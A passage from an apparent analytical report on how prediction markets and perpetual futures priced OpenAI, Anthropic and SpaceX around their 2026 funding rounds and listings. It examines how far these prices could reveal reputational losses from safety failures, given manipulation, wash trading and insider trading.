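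Because the price was fixed, weak demand showed up in the amount raised, not in the valuation. By the lower figure, OpenAI had raised 55% of its reduced target and 37% of the original one. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

The reported reasons have little to do with safety. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which also draws on the *Financial Times*, lists opaque accounts, heavy spending and competition from Anthropic's flotation. Investors had also learned in September that OpenAI's revenue was well below its earlier figures. The company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. If that loss was all cash, the $11 billion would last about ten weeks, which helps explain why OpenAI kept looking for money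 in a bad market.

The market as a whole had also fallen. Reuters reported that some investors were valuing Anthropic's planned listing at about $1.5 trillion in early November, compared with earlier hopes of roughly $2 trillion. That 25% fall was more than twice the cut in OpenAI's asking price in percentage terms. An analyst who attributed the whole $150 billion cut to OpenAI's own conduct would be ignoring the larger fall at its closest rival.

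Almost everything known about the negotiation comes from unnamed people, many of whom had money at stake. Investors who want a lower price gain from reports of weak demand, and a company gains from reports of eager bidders. Investors who sign in December will presumably pay the price OpenAI set on 22 October, whatever has happened since.

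## Prediction markets on valuations and company events

Prediction-market prices can change within minutes of bad news because people trade the contracts around the clock. By contrast, the price in OpenAI's autumn funding round stayed at $1.25 trillion for weeks while some investors cut their commitments. A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents means traders as a group give the event roughly a 30% chance.

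Valuation contracts pay out if a company's value passes a stated level, so most of them should become cheaper when traders expect a reputational loss. Event contracts pay out if something specific happens, such as a chief executive leaving, a company missing a listing date or a regulator imposing a fine. They can show how traders expect safety news to hurt a company, but they don't measure the size of the damage.

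### What event contracts can reveal

Suppose a safety failure could bring a $2 billion fine, and a contract on that fine rises from 10 cents to 40 cents after the news. The expected fine rises from $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion. The extra $0.6 billion is a direct cost, so an observer should subtract it from the company's fall in value before calling the rest reputational. Karpoff and colleagues had no such prices, so they had to use the penalties companies eventually paid.

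A contract on a chief executive's departure is harder to convert into a dollar figure, because the observer also needs to know what the company would be worth without him. If his departure would cut the company's value by 10%, a rise in its probability from 5% to 25% explains a 2% fall. But if investors blame him for the failure and would welcome his exit, the same rise would increase the company's value.

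Much of the betting on unlisted AI companies is about whether and when they will go public. Dune, a data platform, compared Polymarket's odds for Anthropic and OpenAI after both had filed draft prospectuses. Traders gave Anthropic a 74% chance of trading publicly by the end of 2026 and OpenAI a 53% chance, though some of these contracts had few traders. On 19 October, traders on Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, put the chance that Anthropic would announce a listing before the end of the year at 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026). Anthropic listed a month later.

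The two platforms' contracts depend on slightly different events. Dune's comparison uses the first public trade, but Kalshi pays as soon as the regulator approves the prospectus, the company prices its shares or an exchange assigns it a ticker, according to Solflare's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?* A scandal between the pricing and the first trade could therefore prevent a payout on one contract but not the other.

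Listing odds also can't show why a company delays its listing. Any contract on OpenAI listing in 2026 would have lost nearly all its value when Sam Altman ruled that out in September, whatever his reasons.

Contracts on earnings would more directly reflect what a reputational loss does to a business. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that pay $1 if a company's earnings beat analysts' forecasts, and converts their prices into estimates of expected earnings. The method needs published accounts, which OpenAI doesn't provide.

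### Bets on Nasdaq Private Market's price

Polymarket launched valuation contracts on unlisted companies on 19 May 2026. The contracts are grouped into valuation ladders, in which each contract covers the same company but a different threshold. Breen, in *Inside the First Polymarket Private Valuation Markets for OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic*, counted 23 markets that afternoon. OpenAI's ladder for the end of 2026 ran from $500 billion to $3 trillion. Traders put the odds of passing $900 billion at 77% and $1 trillion at 64%.

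Polymarket's valuation contracts settle on the daily price from Nasdaq Private Market, which runs tender offers, under rules set out in Orrery's *Will Anthropic’s valuation hit __ by December 31?* Nasdaq Private Market publishes each trading day's price at 1 p.m. New York time the next day. Polymarket ignores later revisions unless they correct an obvious error, so a poor first estimate can decide a bet.

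A trader is therefore forecasting another proxy, and that proxy's errors carry over to the contract. Suppose a scandal cuts a company's value from $1 trillion to $900 billion, but Nasdaq Private Market has few new trades to work from and lowers its figure only to $950 billion before the deadline. A contract on a fall to $900 billion would pay nothing. A trader who knew the true loss would have bet on it and lost money unless he also understood how slowly the data firm updates its figure.

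Errors in the betting odds could also affect the valuations. In Nasdaq Private Market's *Polymarket Launches Prediction Markets on Private Companies* (2026), its head of data, Rodolfo Sanchez, promotes the odds as a signal for institutional investors. If those investors use the odds when they negotiate second-hand sales, and Nasdaq Private Market records the sales, a mistaken bet can help bring about the valuation it predicted. Unchained reported that the firm agreed to publish the underlying valuations for free, so anyone can compare the odds with the figures they are meant to predict.

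### Contracts that pay on the highest price reached

A contract on a rise to $1 trillion pays if the settlement price reaches that level on any day before the deadline, even if it falls back the next day. This happened with Anthropic within ten days of the launch, when Nasdaq Private Market's price implied a value of $1.004 trillion on 28 May and $996 billion on 29 May. Under the rules, holders of the $1 trillion contract had won on 28 May, and a later scandal could not change the payout.

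Contracts on whether a valuation will touch a threshold by a given date look more optimistic than their traders are. If a price has no trend, then once it touches a threshold it is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of touching the threshold is about twice the chance of finishing above it. In CryptoSlate's *Will Anthropic’s valuation hit __ by December 31?* (2026), the contract on Anthropic reaching $2 trillion stood at 46.5% on 17 June. Without a trend, that implies about a 23% chance that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion or more on 31 December.

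Polymarket also offers contracts on falls, which are more useful for detecting a reputational loss, but they attracted little interest. Orrery's figures from 25 May show no trading in the previous 24 hours in the contract on Anthropic falling to $800 billion. By 17 June, traders put the chance of a fall to $600 billion at 12.5% and the chance of a fall to $800 billion at only 10.5%. Any price at or below $600 billion is also below $800 billion, so there was an error of at least two percentage points in the contracts that a scandal should affect most.

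### A worked example with Anthropic's listing

Brackets are easier to interpret than thresholds because exactly one bracket can resolve to "Yes". The table gives prices from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* in early November 2026, about two weeks before the listing. Buying "No" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "Yes" at 62.7 cents, so each bracket has both a buying and a selling price for "Yes". The last column divides the midpoint of those two prices by 99.3, the sum of the midpoints for the seven brackets in which Anthropic lists.

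| Anthropic's value at listing | Selling price | Buying price | Midpoint | Probability if it lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 0.6¢ | 2.4¢ | 1.5¢ | 1.5% |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1¢ | 7.8¢ | 6.45¢ | 6.5% |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 65.5¢ | 66.0% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15.0¢ | 21.0¢ | 18.0¢ | 18.1% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2¢ | 11.1¢ | 7.15¢ | 7.2% |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3¢ | 0.6¢ | 0.45¢ | 0.5% |
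| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.25¢ | 0.3% |
| No listing by the end of 2027 | 0.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 1.6¢ | – |
| Total | 87.8¢ | 114.0¢ | 100.9¢ | 100% |

Buying every outcome would cost $1.14 for a guaranteed $1, and selling every outcome would bring in 88 cents, so the calculation uses midpoints.

To estimate the mean, multiply each probability by the middle of its bracket and add the results. The two open-ended brackets have no middle, so this calculation assumes $1.125 trillion and $2.625 trillion:

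Mean = (1.5% × 1.125) + (6.5% × 1.375) + (66.0% × 1.625) + … ≈ $1.69 trillion

The spread, measured as the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), is about $0.20 trillion, or 12% of the mean. The mean would be $1.70 trillion using only buying prices and $1.67 trillion using only selling prices, a difference of nearly 2% that doesn't reflect any change in opinion.

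Suppose a scandal cuts every trader's estimate by 5%. If the estimates were spread evenly within each bracket, the leading bracket would fall from 66% to about 52% and the one below it would rise from 6.5% to about 26%, which would be easy to see. But if most traders had expected a figure close to $1.65 trillion, they would now expect about $1.57 trillion. Prices might hardly change despite this loss of more than $80 billion, because both figures are in the same $250 billion bracket.

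Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar claims. By that measure, the estimate was 13% too high, or slightly less than one standard deviation. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) puts the value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, when the shares closed at $97.17. But the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion if only shares already issued are counted, and traders had given the bracket containing that figure a 1.5% chance.

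### How the share count moved the odds on listing day

The difference between the two counts mattered for a separate Polymarket contract on Anthropic's value at the close of its first day. Under the contract's rules, which Struct reproduces, that value is the closing price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, reported that the odds of a close above $1.5 trillion had fallen from 89.6% a month earlier to 28% on the morning of the listing. Over the same month, the odds for the $1.25–1.50 trillion bracket rose from 8% to 62%, and they had been at 40% the day before the listing.

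Anthropic had just received good news, since investors had paid more than the $70 to $78 a share it originally asked for. Duprey attributes the gap to the share count. With about 13.3 billion shares outstanding, rather than the roughly 18 billion on the wider count, the price would have had to rise 36% in a day, to about $113, for the valuation to pass $1.5 trillion. At the closing price, the narrower count gives a value of $1.29 trillion, inside the bracket traders had come to favor. A weaker market for technology shares may explain some of the earlier decline.

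Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the day the odds fell, so treating the fall as a judgment on the company's conduct would have been badly misleading. The long-running ladder has the same weakness because its measure of value changes when a company lists. It uses Nasdaq Private Market's valuation before the listing and the share price multiplied by outstanding common shares afterwards. When Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, the company was worth $2.01 trillion on the wider share count and about $1.48 trillion on the narrower one.

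### The test on Anthropic's May 2026 round

Anthropic's funding round of 28 May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, gave researchers a chance to check the new ladders against a real deal. Route5 AI's *The first public valuation test for commitments* used prices from two days before the announcement and estimated Anthropic's current value in three steps:

1. It adjusted any prices that were out of order, such as a higher threshold with better odds than a lower one.
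2. It found the valuation that Anthropic had a 50% chance of reaching by each deadline. For 30 June this was $1.18 trillion.
3. It drew a line through the estimates for 30 June and 31 December and extended it back to 26 May, which gave $1.077 trillion.

The result was 11.6% above the price of the round. The same method valued OpenAI at $849 billion, within 0.4% of its March valuation, so it did not inflate every company's valuation.

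Route5 AI compares the 11.6% error with the 61% error of someone who still relied on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. That standard is easy to beat, because rumours had already put the next round at about $900 billion before the new money. This proved exactly right, as Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. Nasdaq Private Market's figure for 26 May was $993 billion, only 2.9% above the round. Traders may have been right to predict a higher valuation, since they were betting on future prices and the investors had probably agreed theirs some time earlier.

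The third step has a large effect on the answer. A straight line assumes that the 50% valuation rises steadily with time. But the distance a price wanders without a trend grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to go twice as far. Fitting that curve to the same two deadlines gives about $850 billion for 26 May, which is 12% below the round, while the straight line gives 12% above it. Traders did expect some upward trend, with a listing approaching, so the best estimate probably lies between the two. Because the choice of curve changes the answer by more than $200 billion, the level of a ladder is a poor guide to a company's value.

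Hourly changes should be more reliable, because the same assumption applies before and after the news. After Anthropic's announcement, the estimate fell by about 3% in two hours and recovered within a day. But OpenAI's estimate fell by 4% between 26 and 29 May, and Route5 AI could not tell whether the cause was Anthropic's deal, a change across the sector or thin trading. Someone looking for the effect of a safety story that week could easily have blamed the drop on the story. The data cover less than 11 days and about $2 million of trading.

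CoinMarketCap's *The Pre-IPO Market, On-Chain* (2026) cites SpaceX as evidence that small prediction markets can be accurate. On 10 June, traders gave a 93% chance to the bracket that contained SpaceX's listing valuation, but the company had announced its share price a week earlier, so they had little left to predict.

### Whether manipulators can move the odds

Someone who wants a company to look healthy could buy contracts on a high valuation. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argued that such manipulation can make prices more accurate. Suppose a contract is worth 40 cents and a manipulator offers 60. Anyone who knows this can sell to him and expect to gain 20 cents. The more money he is willing to lose, the more other traders can earn by researching the question. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the traders' extra research improves the average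 accuracy of prices by more than his trades reduce it.

The argument holds only if traders can win enough to pay for their research. CoinMarketCap put the total value of open bets in June 2026 at about $0.7 million for OpenAI and $0.6 million for Anthropic. An investment firm would struggle to justify an analyst's salary for a share of that. Many well-informed investors also can't legally take part. According to Axios' *Polymarket expands into private share bets (sort of)* (2026), Polymarket offers the valuation contracts only on its offshore platform because US law treats bets on share values as securities products, though some Americans get around the restriction.

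Experiments on manipulating betting markets have produced mixed results. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them shortly before the race. Other bettors barely reacted. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) tested 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money. The researchers bet "yes" in some randomly chosen markets and "no" in others. Prices were still higher in the "yes" markets after 60 days, although the effect had faded. It faded more in markets with many traders or an outside source of estimates.

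Valuation ladders can be checked against Nasdaq Private Market's daily price, so it should be hard to push their odds far from what that price implies when the deadline is near. But few people trade them. The contract on Anthropic falling to $800 billion had about $25,000 of waiting orders on 25 May. Someone who spent $10,000 on that contract at an average of 20 cents, when it was worth 10 cents, would get 50,000 contracts worth $5,000 in total. Creating a scare about a trillion-dollar company would therefore cost an expected $5,000, and creating false calm after a scandal would cost a similar amount.

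Moving the settlement price would be more expensive because a manipulator would have to overpay for actual shares. Overpaying by 5% on a $25 million purchase, about the practical minimum for Anthropic stock in September 2026, would cost an extra $1.25 million, more than all the money at stake in Anthropic's ladder in June.

Trading volume can also mislead. In a wash trade, a person trades with himself or a partner without changing anyone's position. This makes a contract look busier than it is and can leave a false latest price. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found suspicious trades in 600 Polymarket markets by looking for simple patterns, such as one account on both sides. The suspicious share was 0.97% in the typical market and 22.2% in the highest. These figures are lower bounds because the method misses rings of several accounts.

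*Whether Is Not When* (2026) searched for such rings in contracts with deadlines. Its method scores each account by how much of its trading took place in markets where it ended with no position. It then repeatedly blends this score with those of the account's trading partners, so that accounts that trade mostly with suspicious accounts are also treated as suspicious. The method flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. If that rate applied to the contract in the worked example, about $44,000 of its $319,000 in volume would be fake.

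### Trading on inside information

Employees often learn of safety failures before the public does, and prediction markets give them a way to profit from that knowledge. *ForesightFlow* (2026) lists several OpenAI product launches among the events that people seem to have bet on with inside knowledge. It cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that suspiciously well-timed bets on Polymarket earned about $143 million over two years. That figure comes from a statistical screen, so it may include some profits that came from skill or luck rather than inside knowledge.

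A small number of well-informed accounts may largely set prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that, of the 1.72 million Polymarket accounts studied, 3.14% were responsible for most of the movement towards the correct price. It also identifies 1,950 accounts that may have used non-public information. Of the documented insider cases, 87.5% involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date, the same form as contracts on a company's listing.

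Insiders make prices more accurate but the reaction to a news story harder to measure. Suppose traders put the chance of an AI company listing by December at 70%. Employees who know about a hidden safety failure sell until the odds reach 55%. Two days later a newspaper reveals the failure, and the odds fall to 50%. An observer who compares the day before the story with the day after finds a drop of 5 percentage points, although the failure caused a drop of 20.

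In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). They accused a US Army sergeant of using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. If the case deters employees of AI companies from trading on inside information, the odds will be fairer to other traders but slower to reflect safety failures that the public doesn't know about.

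## Perpetual futures on unlisted companies

Unlike a prediction-market ladder, a perpetual future has a single price for the whole company, which traders can move by a fraction of a percent at any hour. It also lets pessimists bet on a fall without owning or borrowing shares. The main difficulty is that until the company lists, traders have no public share price to use to correct errors in the contract's price.

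### How the contract works

Two traders who disagree about a company's value take opposite sides of a contract. The buyer (the "long") gains if the price rises, and the seller (the "short") gains if it falls. No shares change hands and neither trader has any claim on the company's shares, so the warnings that sank the PreStocks tokens in May did not directly threaten these contracts.

Traders usually borrow to make bigger bets. With 3x leverage, a $1,000 deposit supports a $3,000 position, so if the price falls 10%, a trader betting on a rise loses $300, or 30% of the deposit. The exchange forcibly closes a losing position before the deposit runs out, which is called liquidation. These forced sales can push the price down further and trigger more liquidations.

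An ordinary future settles at the market price on a fixed date, which keeps its price close to the market price as the date approaches. A perpetual future has no settlement date, so exchanges use funding payments instead, as Block Scholes' *How On-Chain Markets Have Priced Recent IPOs* (2026) describes. At regular intervals, longs pay shorts if the contract trades above a reference price, and shorts pay longs if it trades below.

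The reference price for a contract on Microsoft is Microsoft's share price. Suppose the shares cost $100 and the contract costs $105. A trader can short the contract, buy the shares and collect the payments with little risk. If enough traders do this, the two prices will converge. Nobody can easily do this with OpenAI, so exchanges have to construct a reference price, much of it from the contract's own trading.

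### The reference price for OpenAI

The best-documented OpenAI contract ran on Ventuals, a platform built on the blockchain-based exchange Hyperliquid. Ventuals quoted valuations in billions of dollars, so a price of $1,388 meant $1.388 trillion. Protos' *Hyperliquid SpaceX perp plummeted before Blue Origin explosion* gives the weights in its formula:

Reference price = ⅓ × outside valuation + ⅔ × two-hour average of the contract's price

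The outside valuation came from Notice, a firm that collects data on private share sales. The average gives recent prices the most weight.

Suppose the outside valuation, the contract and the reference all start at $1,000. Buyers then push the contract to $1,200 and hold it there, although nothing has happened at the company. The table assumes that the average closes 63% of the remaining gap every two hours.

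| Hours since the purchase | Contract | Two-hour average | Reference price | Premium over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 20.0% |
| 2 | $1,200 | $1,126 | $1,084 | 10.7% |
| 4 | $1,200 | $1,173 | $1,115 | 7.6% |
| 8 | $1,200 | $1,196 | $1,131 | 6.1% |

The premium shrinks by more than two thirds in eight hours because the reference price rises toward the contract price. Funding payments shrink with the premium, so buyers pay less and less to keep the contract overpriced.

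The data site DefiLlama (2026) listed the OpenAI contract at $1,388 and its reference price at $1,207 on 3 June 2026, a premium of about 15%. If the two-hour average was close to the current price, the formula implies an outside valuation of about $845 billion (3 × 1,207 − 2 × 1,388), close to the $852 billion valuation in OpenAI's March funding round. The contract was therefore about 64% above the implied outside valuation. Under this formula, even a contract at twice the outside valuation would eventually show a premium of only 20% over the reference price.

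Open interest, the total value of open positions, was $3.5 million. Trading volume over the previous 24 hours was $96,509, about a fifth of the average bid for OpenAI shares that Forge listed in October.

Around the end of May, traders betting on a higher price were paying those betting against it (shorts) at a rate of about 46% a year, according to loris.tools, yet the premium persisted. One reason may be that a short with 3x leverage loses the whole deposit if the price rises by a third, and a contract 64% above the outside data could still rise further. According to DefiLlama's *Ventuals OpenAI Valuation Perp*, Ventuals also capped open interest in OpenAI at $5 million, which left little room for a large investor.

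### How a stock split looked like a 45% loss

In May 2026 SpaceX split each of its shares into five. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company's estimate of a share's fair value fell from $526.59 to $105.32. The split did not change the company's total value.

On 28 May the Ventuals contract on SpaceX fell from $2,286 to $1,299 in seven minutes and recovered almost completely within the next ten, according to Protos' timeline. The Block's *Ventuals to compensate traders after pre-IPO SpaceX perps plunge 45% on Hyperliquid* (2026) puts the low at $1,254. Ventuals blamed incorrect data from an outside supplier, and Unchained traced the error to the split. The exchange force-closed 1,393 positions worth $1.51 million.

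The formula helps explain the size of the crash. If the supplier used the new share price with the old share count, its valuation of the company would have fallen by 80%. That valuation had a weight of one third, so the reference price would have fallen by about 27%. Ventuals let the contract trade up to 20% below its reference, so the contract's price could immediately fall by about 41% (0.73 × 0.80 = 0.59). After that, the contract's own lower price would have started to pull the reference down further.

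The 20% limit gives little protection even when the outside data are correct. If sellers keep a contract at the bottom of its permitted range, the reference falls too, and the range falls with it. A contract that started at $1,000 could fall as far as about $571 this way while the outside valuation stayed the same.

That night a rocket belonging to SpaceX's competitor Blue Origin exploded during a test. Some crypto commentators linked the explosion to the crash, though the crash had happened nine hours earlier. A table of daily lows would show the crash on the same date as the explosion, so a reader could easily assume that the explosion caused it.

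OKX rescaled its SpaceX contract on 2 June, and Coinbase switched its own from company valuation to price per share on 11 June, according to Arrakis Finance's *How Six Venues Priced the SpaceX IPO Before Nasdaq Did*. A chart of either contract would show a huge false jump or fall unless it was corrected for the change.

### Listing-day tests

Once a company lists, its contract price can be compared with a public share price. The table covers three companies that listed on Nasdaq in 2026 after trading as contracts on Trade.xyz, another platform built on Hyperliquid. The prices come from *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter in which Hyperliquid Policy Center and Trade.xyz ask the US securities regulator to consider allowing such contracts. Both organizations have an interest in showing that the contracts work, but the letter includes the less flattering prices from the day before each listing.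 The percentages show how far each contract price was from the opening share price.

| Company | Contract, day before | Contract, just before first trade | Opening price | First close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras (chips), 14 May | $289 (−17%) | $342.16 (−2%) | $350 | $311.07 |
| Quantinuum (quantum computing), 4 June | $97.43 (+43%) | $72.92 (+7%) | $68 | $60.38 |
| SpaceX, 12 June | $172.84 (+15%) | $157.59 (+5%) | $150 | $160.95 |

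The average error, ignoring its direction, was 25% the day before trading began and 5% just before it began. Most of the improvement probably came from information that Nasdaq publishes before the first trade. A newly listed share starts trading through an auction, often well after the opening bell. While orders come in, Nasdaq publishes the price at which they would currently match, and traders can use that price to trade the contract.

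SpaceX's auction ended more than two hours after the opening bell. Arrakis Finance therefore averages each contract's price over the hour before the bell, when traders have not yet seen any signals from that day's auction. By this measure, Trade.xyz's contracts were priced 18% too high for SpaceX, 37% too high for Quantinuum and 18.5% too low for Cerebras.

The praise the Cerebras contract received gives a poor picture of its result. Ved, in *Hyperliquid*, found that the contract's average price over the last hour before the first trade, $354.54, was within 1.3% of the opening price. Arrakis Finance's earlier reading works out at about $285, so the contract had risen by almost a quarter between the two readings.

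The perpetual future on SK Hynix, a Korean chipmaker that listed in New York in July, provides some evidence that traders do more than copy press reports. Reports of the auction pointed to an opening price near $174, but the contract stood at $169.26 a minute before the shares opened at $170. However, SK Hynix already had shares in Seoul, so traders had a public price to work from.

### Why the published errors for SpaceX differ

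Published errors for SpaceX range from about 5% to 19%. They depend on the hour of the reading and on whether the analyst compares it with the offer price (what investors paid the company), the first trade or the first day's close:

| Reading of the Trade.xyz contract | Against the offer, $135 | Against the open, $150 | Against the close, $160.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before, $172.84 | +28% | +15% | +7% |
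| Hour before the bell, about $177 | +31% | +18% | +10% |
| Just before the first trade, $157.59 | +17% | +5% | −2% |

The 19% figure comes from Allium's *Three onchain venues priced SpaceX within 19% of its open* (2026). Despite the title, Allium published it on 11 June, the day before SpaceX began trading. The figure is the gap between a valuation of about $2.1 trillion, drawn from Ventuals, Trade.xyz and Polymarket, and the $1.77 trillion implied by the offer price. SpaceX opened at a valuation of about $1.96 trillion, so the $2.1 trillion valuation was only about 7% above the open.

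The offer price is the weakest of the three benchmarks, because companies and their banks often set it low on purpose. The opening price has problems too. SpaceX's shares averaged $160.97 in their first half hour, 7% above the first trade, so a contract price of $161 would have looked inaccurate against the opening price even though it almost matched the half-hour average.

### Anthropic's listing

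Anthropic's contracts attracted much more money than OpenAI's had on Ventuals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026) reported $422 million in open positions on Binance and Hyperliquid two days before the listing, compared with $251 million for SpaceX at a similar stage.

On 10 November, while Anthropic was asking investors for $70 to $78 a share, a Hyperliquid contract implied a price of $98, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026). On listing day it implied $104, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)首日交易或大涨逾25% 永续合约暗示开盘价达104美元 估值逼近1.83万亿美元* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so $104 was 7% below the open and 7% above the close.

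The earlier reading was 12% below the open but within 1% of the close. Luck may explain part of the match with the close, since AI stocks fell in the days between. The pattern also suggests that traders on the last morning were trying to predict how excited buyers would be at the first trade, rather than valuing the company. 金融界 published the $104 figure at 10:52 a.m. New York time, more than an hour after the opening bell, so traders may already have seen signals from the auction.

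### When a listing is months away

A trader who shorts an overpriced contract just before a listing expects to learn within hours whether the bet was right. Once the shares trade, the exchange replaces the constructed reference price with the real share price and restores normal funding payments. Because traders expect this switch, their trades keep the contract closer to the likely share price before the listing. In the weeks after Ventuals launched its OpenAI contract, nobody could know when, or whether, such a switch would come.

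Trade.xyz's own letter similarly describes its contracts as useful only when a listing is imminent, and its five completed markets had lasted between one and 25 days. Before a listing, the reference price is a 30-minute average based on the contract's own order book, with no outside valuation, and funding payments are typically 1% of their usual strength. If a listing falls through, the contract normally settles at its own average price since launch, so a trader who was right that the company was worth half as much could still collect very little.

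Even in the final weeks before a listing, bad news could move a contract in the wrong direction. Cerebras's contract traded at around $280 to $310 until 4 May, when the company's banks proposed an offer price of $115 to $125. It then dropped to about $200, a fall of roughly a third, according to Block Scholes. But banks often start low, and the shares opened at $350 ten days later, so the drop was a poor measure of what investors thought of Cerebras.

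Prices for Anthropic in August show why a contract's price level is hard to interpret when a listing is further away. DefiLlama's *The rise of HIP-3 pre-IPO markets, and how to price them* put the average valuation across 18 exchanges and platforms at $1.96 trillion, 42% above Anthropic's value in the second-hand market. On the wider share count, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. The contract valuation had been 12% above that figure, and the second-hand valuation, at $1.38 trillion, had been 21% below it. That comparison favours the contracts, though Anthropic's prospects and the market for AI stocks had changed in between. Contract traders were also estimating a future listing price, while second-hand buyers had to consider fees, delays and transfer restrictions.

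As with a closed-end fund, a fall in the premium can look like a loss of value. If a contract trades at a 64% premium to the outside valuation and the premium drops to 50% during a scandal, the contract's price falls by 8.5% even if the outside valuation doesn't change. Traders could have lost trust in the company or just lost interest in the contract.

### Ventuals' closure and the remaining contracts

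On 15 June, three days after SpaceX listed, Ventuals announced that it was closing. Its team joined another project on Hyperliquid. BeInCrypto's *Ventuals Exit Costs Hyperliquid Two High-Profile AI Markets* reported that Ventuals had a lifetime trading volume of more than $650 million and that Trade.xyz now had about 95% of Hyperliquid's trading in unlisted companies.

Ventuals stopped trading in OpenAI that morning and settled every position at the contract's average price over the previous 24 hours, $1,341.80, according to Coin Insider's *Ventuals Shuts Down OpenAI and Anthropic Markets on Hyperliquid*. A trader who had shorted OpenAI at $1,388 on 3 June, convinced that it was worth its March valuation of $852 billion, would have earned 39% if the price had fallen to that level. He would instead have made about 3%, plus perhaps another 2% in funding payments, because OpenAI had not listed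 and the final price depended on what other traders had been paying.

The closure also ended the price record. Comparing how OpenAI's price reacted to events in May and September means switching to another exchange, where the reference price and the traders are different. Arrakis Finance found that SpaceX prices on different exchanges were at times 10% apart in the early weeks.

Several other platforms have offered OpenAI contracts. Lighter was quoting one in July 2026, according to Allium's *Gain exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI before the IPO* (2026). Kraken's *Trade Anthropic and Open AI at up to 5x leverage* advertises another. Trade.xyz usually waits until a company is close to listing, so it may not offer an OpenAI contract until 2027.

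Kraken's design adds a small delay. It calculates traders' profits and losses from a "mark price", which it keeps within 0.25% of a smoothed reference price. Brief spikes therefore don't trigger liquidations, and a lasting change reaches the mark price over minutes. The prices of actual trades are better for studying the effect of a safety story, because the mark price may still be adjusting after traders have reacted.

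### Speed against noise and manipulation

These contracts trade at all hours, including weekends, so a trader can sell within seconds of a safety failure, whereas second-hand sales and fund marks take weeks or months to reflect one. A 5% cut in everyone's estimate of the company's value should also move the price by about 5%, which isn't true of prediction-market brackets.

Speed helps only if the price is calm enough for the reaction to stand out. Arrakis Finance calculated how much three contracts fluctuated on Trade.xyz before their listings. Dividing its annual figures by the square root of 365 gives a typical daily movement:

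| Contract | Annual volatility | Typical daily movement | Average daily trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 282% | 15% | $3.7 million |
| Quantinuum | 190% | 10% | $2.6 million |
| SpaceX | 60% | 3% | $30.6 million |

A 5% reputational loss would be indistinguishable from an ordinary day's price movement for Cerebras or Quantinuum, but it might be visible for SpaceX. The OpenAI contract on Ventuals traded less in a day than any of those three, and much of its apparent stability could have come from hours in which nobody traded.

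Some price movements have nothing to do with the company. Traders on these exchanges also bet on bitcoin, oil, gold and technology stocks, often with borrowed money. If bitcoin falls sharply, they may sell their OpenAI contracts to cover their losses. Block Scholes describes how traders' attention moved from precious metals in early 2026 to oil after the war with Iran began, and then to chip stocks and companies about to list. Such a shift could reduce trading in OpenAI contracts and make their prices more erratic. News about AI in general also affects prices. In November Anthropic's contracts fell along with AI stocks, according to 金融界's *AI抛售潮压不住市场热情！Anthropic(ANT.US)永续合约押注“上市即涨”，隐含估值约达1.7万亿美元* (2026).

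The cost of moving a contract's price varies widely between exchanges. Just before SpaceX listed, OKX had about $1.28 million of waiting orders within 0.5% of the current price, Trade.xyz had about $150,000, and Ventuals had $3,100. A few thousand dollars could therefore have moved SpaceX's price on Ventuals by half a percent, and the two-hour average would have carried part of that change into the reference price.

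Keeping a price up for longer costs more, but not much for a trillion-dollar company. In early June, Ventuals' cap on open positions in OpenAI left room for another $1.5 million. A buyer who took all of it with 3x leverage would have needed a $500,000 deposit and paid less than $2,000 a day in funding at the rate loris.tools recorded. The buyer would have risked the deposit if the price fell, but would also have used up the remaining room. Anyone who then wanted to short OpenAI because of a safety failure would have had to wait for another trader to close a position.

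It is harder for a trader to move prices in larger markets, though a few traders can still account for a large share of the trading. SpaceX's contract on Trade.xyz attracted 17,882 accounts before the listing, and the ten most active accounted for 26% of trading by people accepting existing offers. Cerebras's contract had only 2,600 accounts, and the ten most active accounted for 15.5%.

Trade.xyz blocks US users. Unless they evade the block, this excludes most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who are the people most likely to know about a safety failure. In their letter, Trade.xyz and the Hyperliquid Policy Center said that any US rules should address manipulation and insider trading by platform operators.

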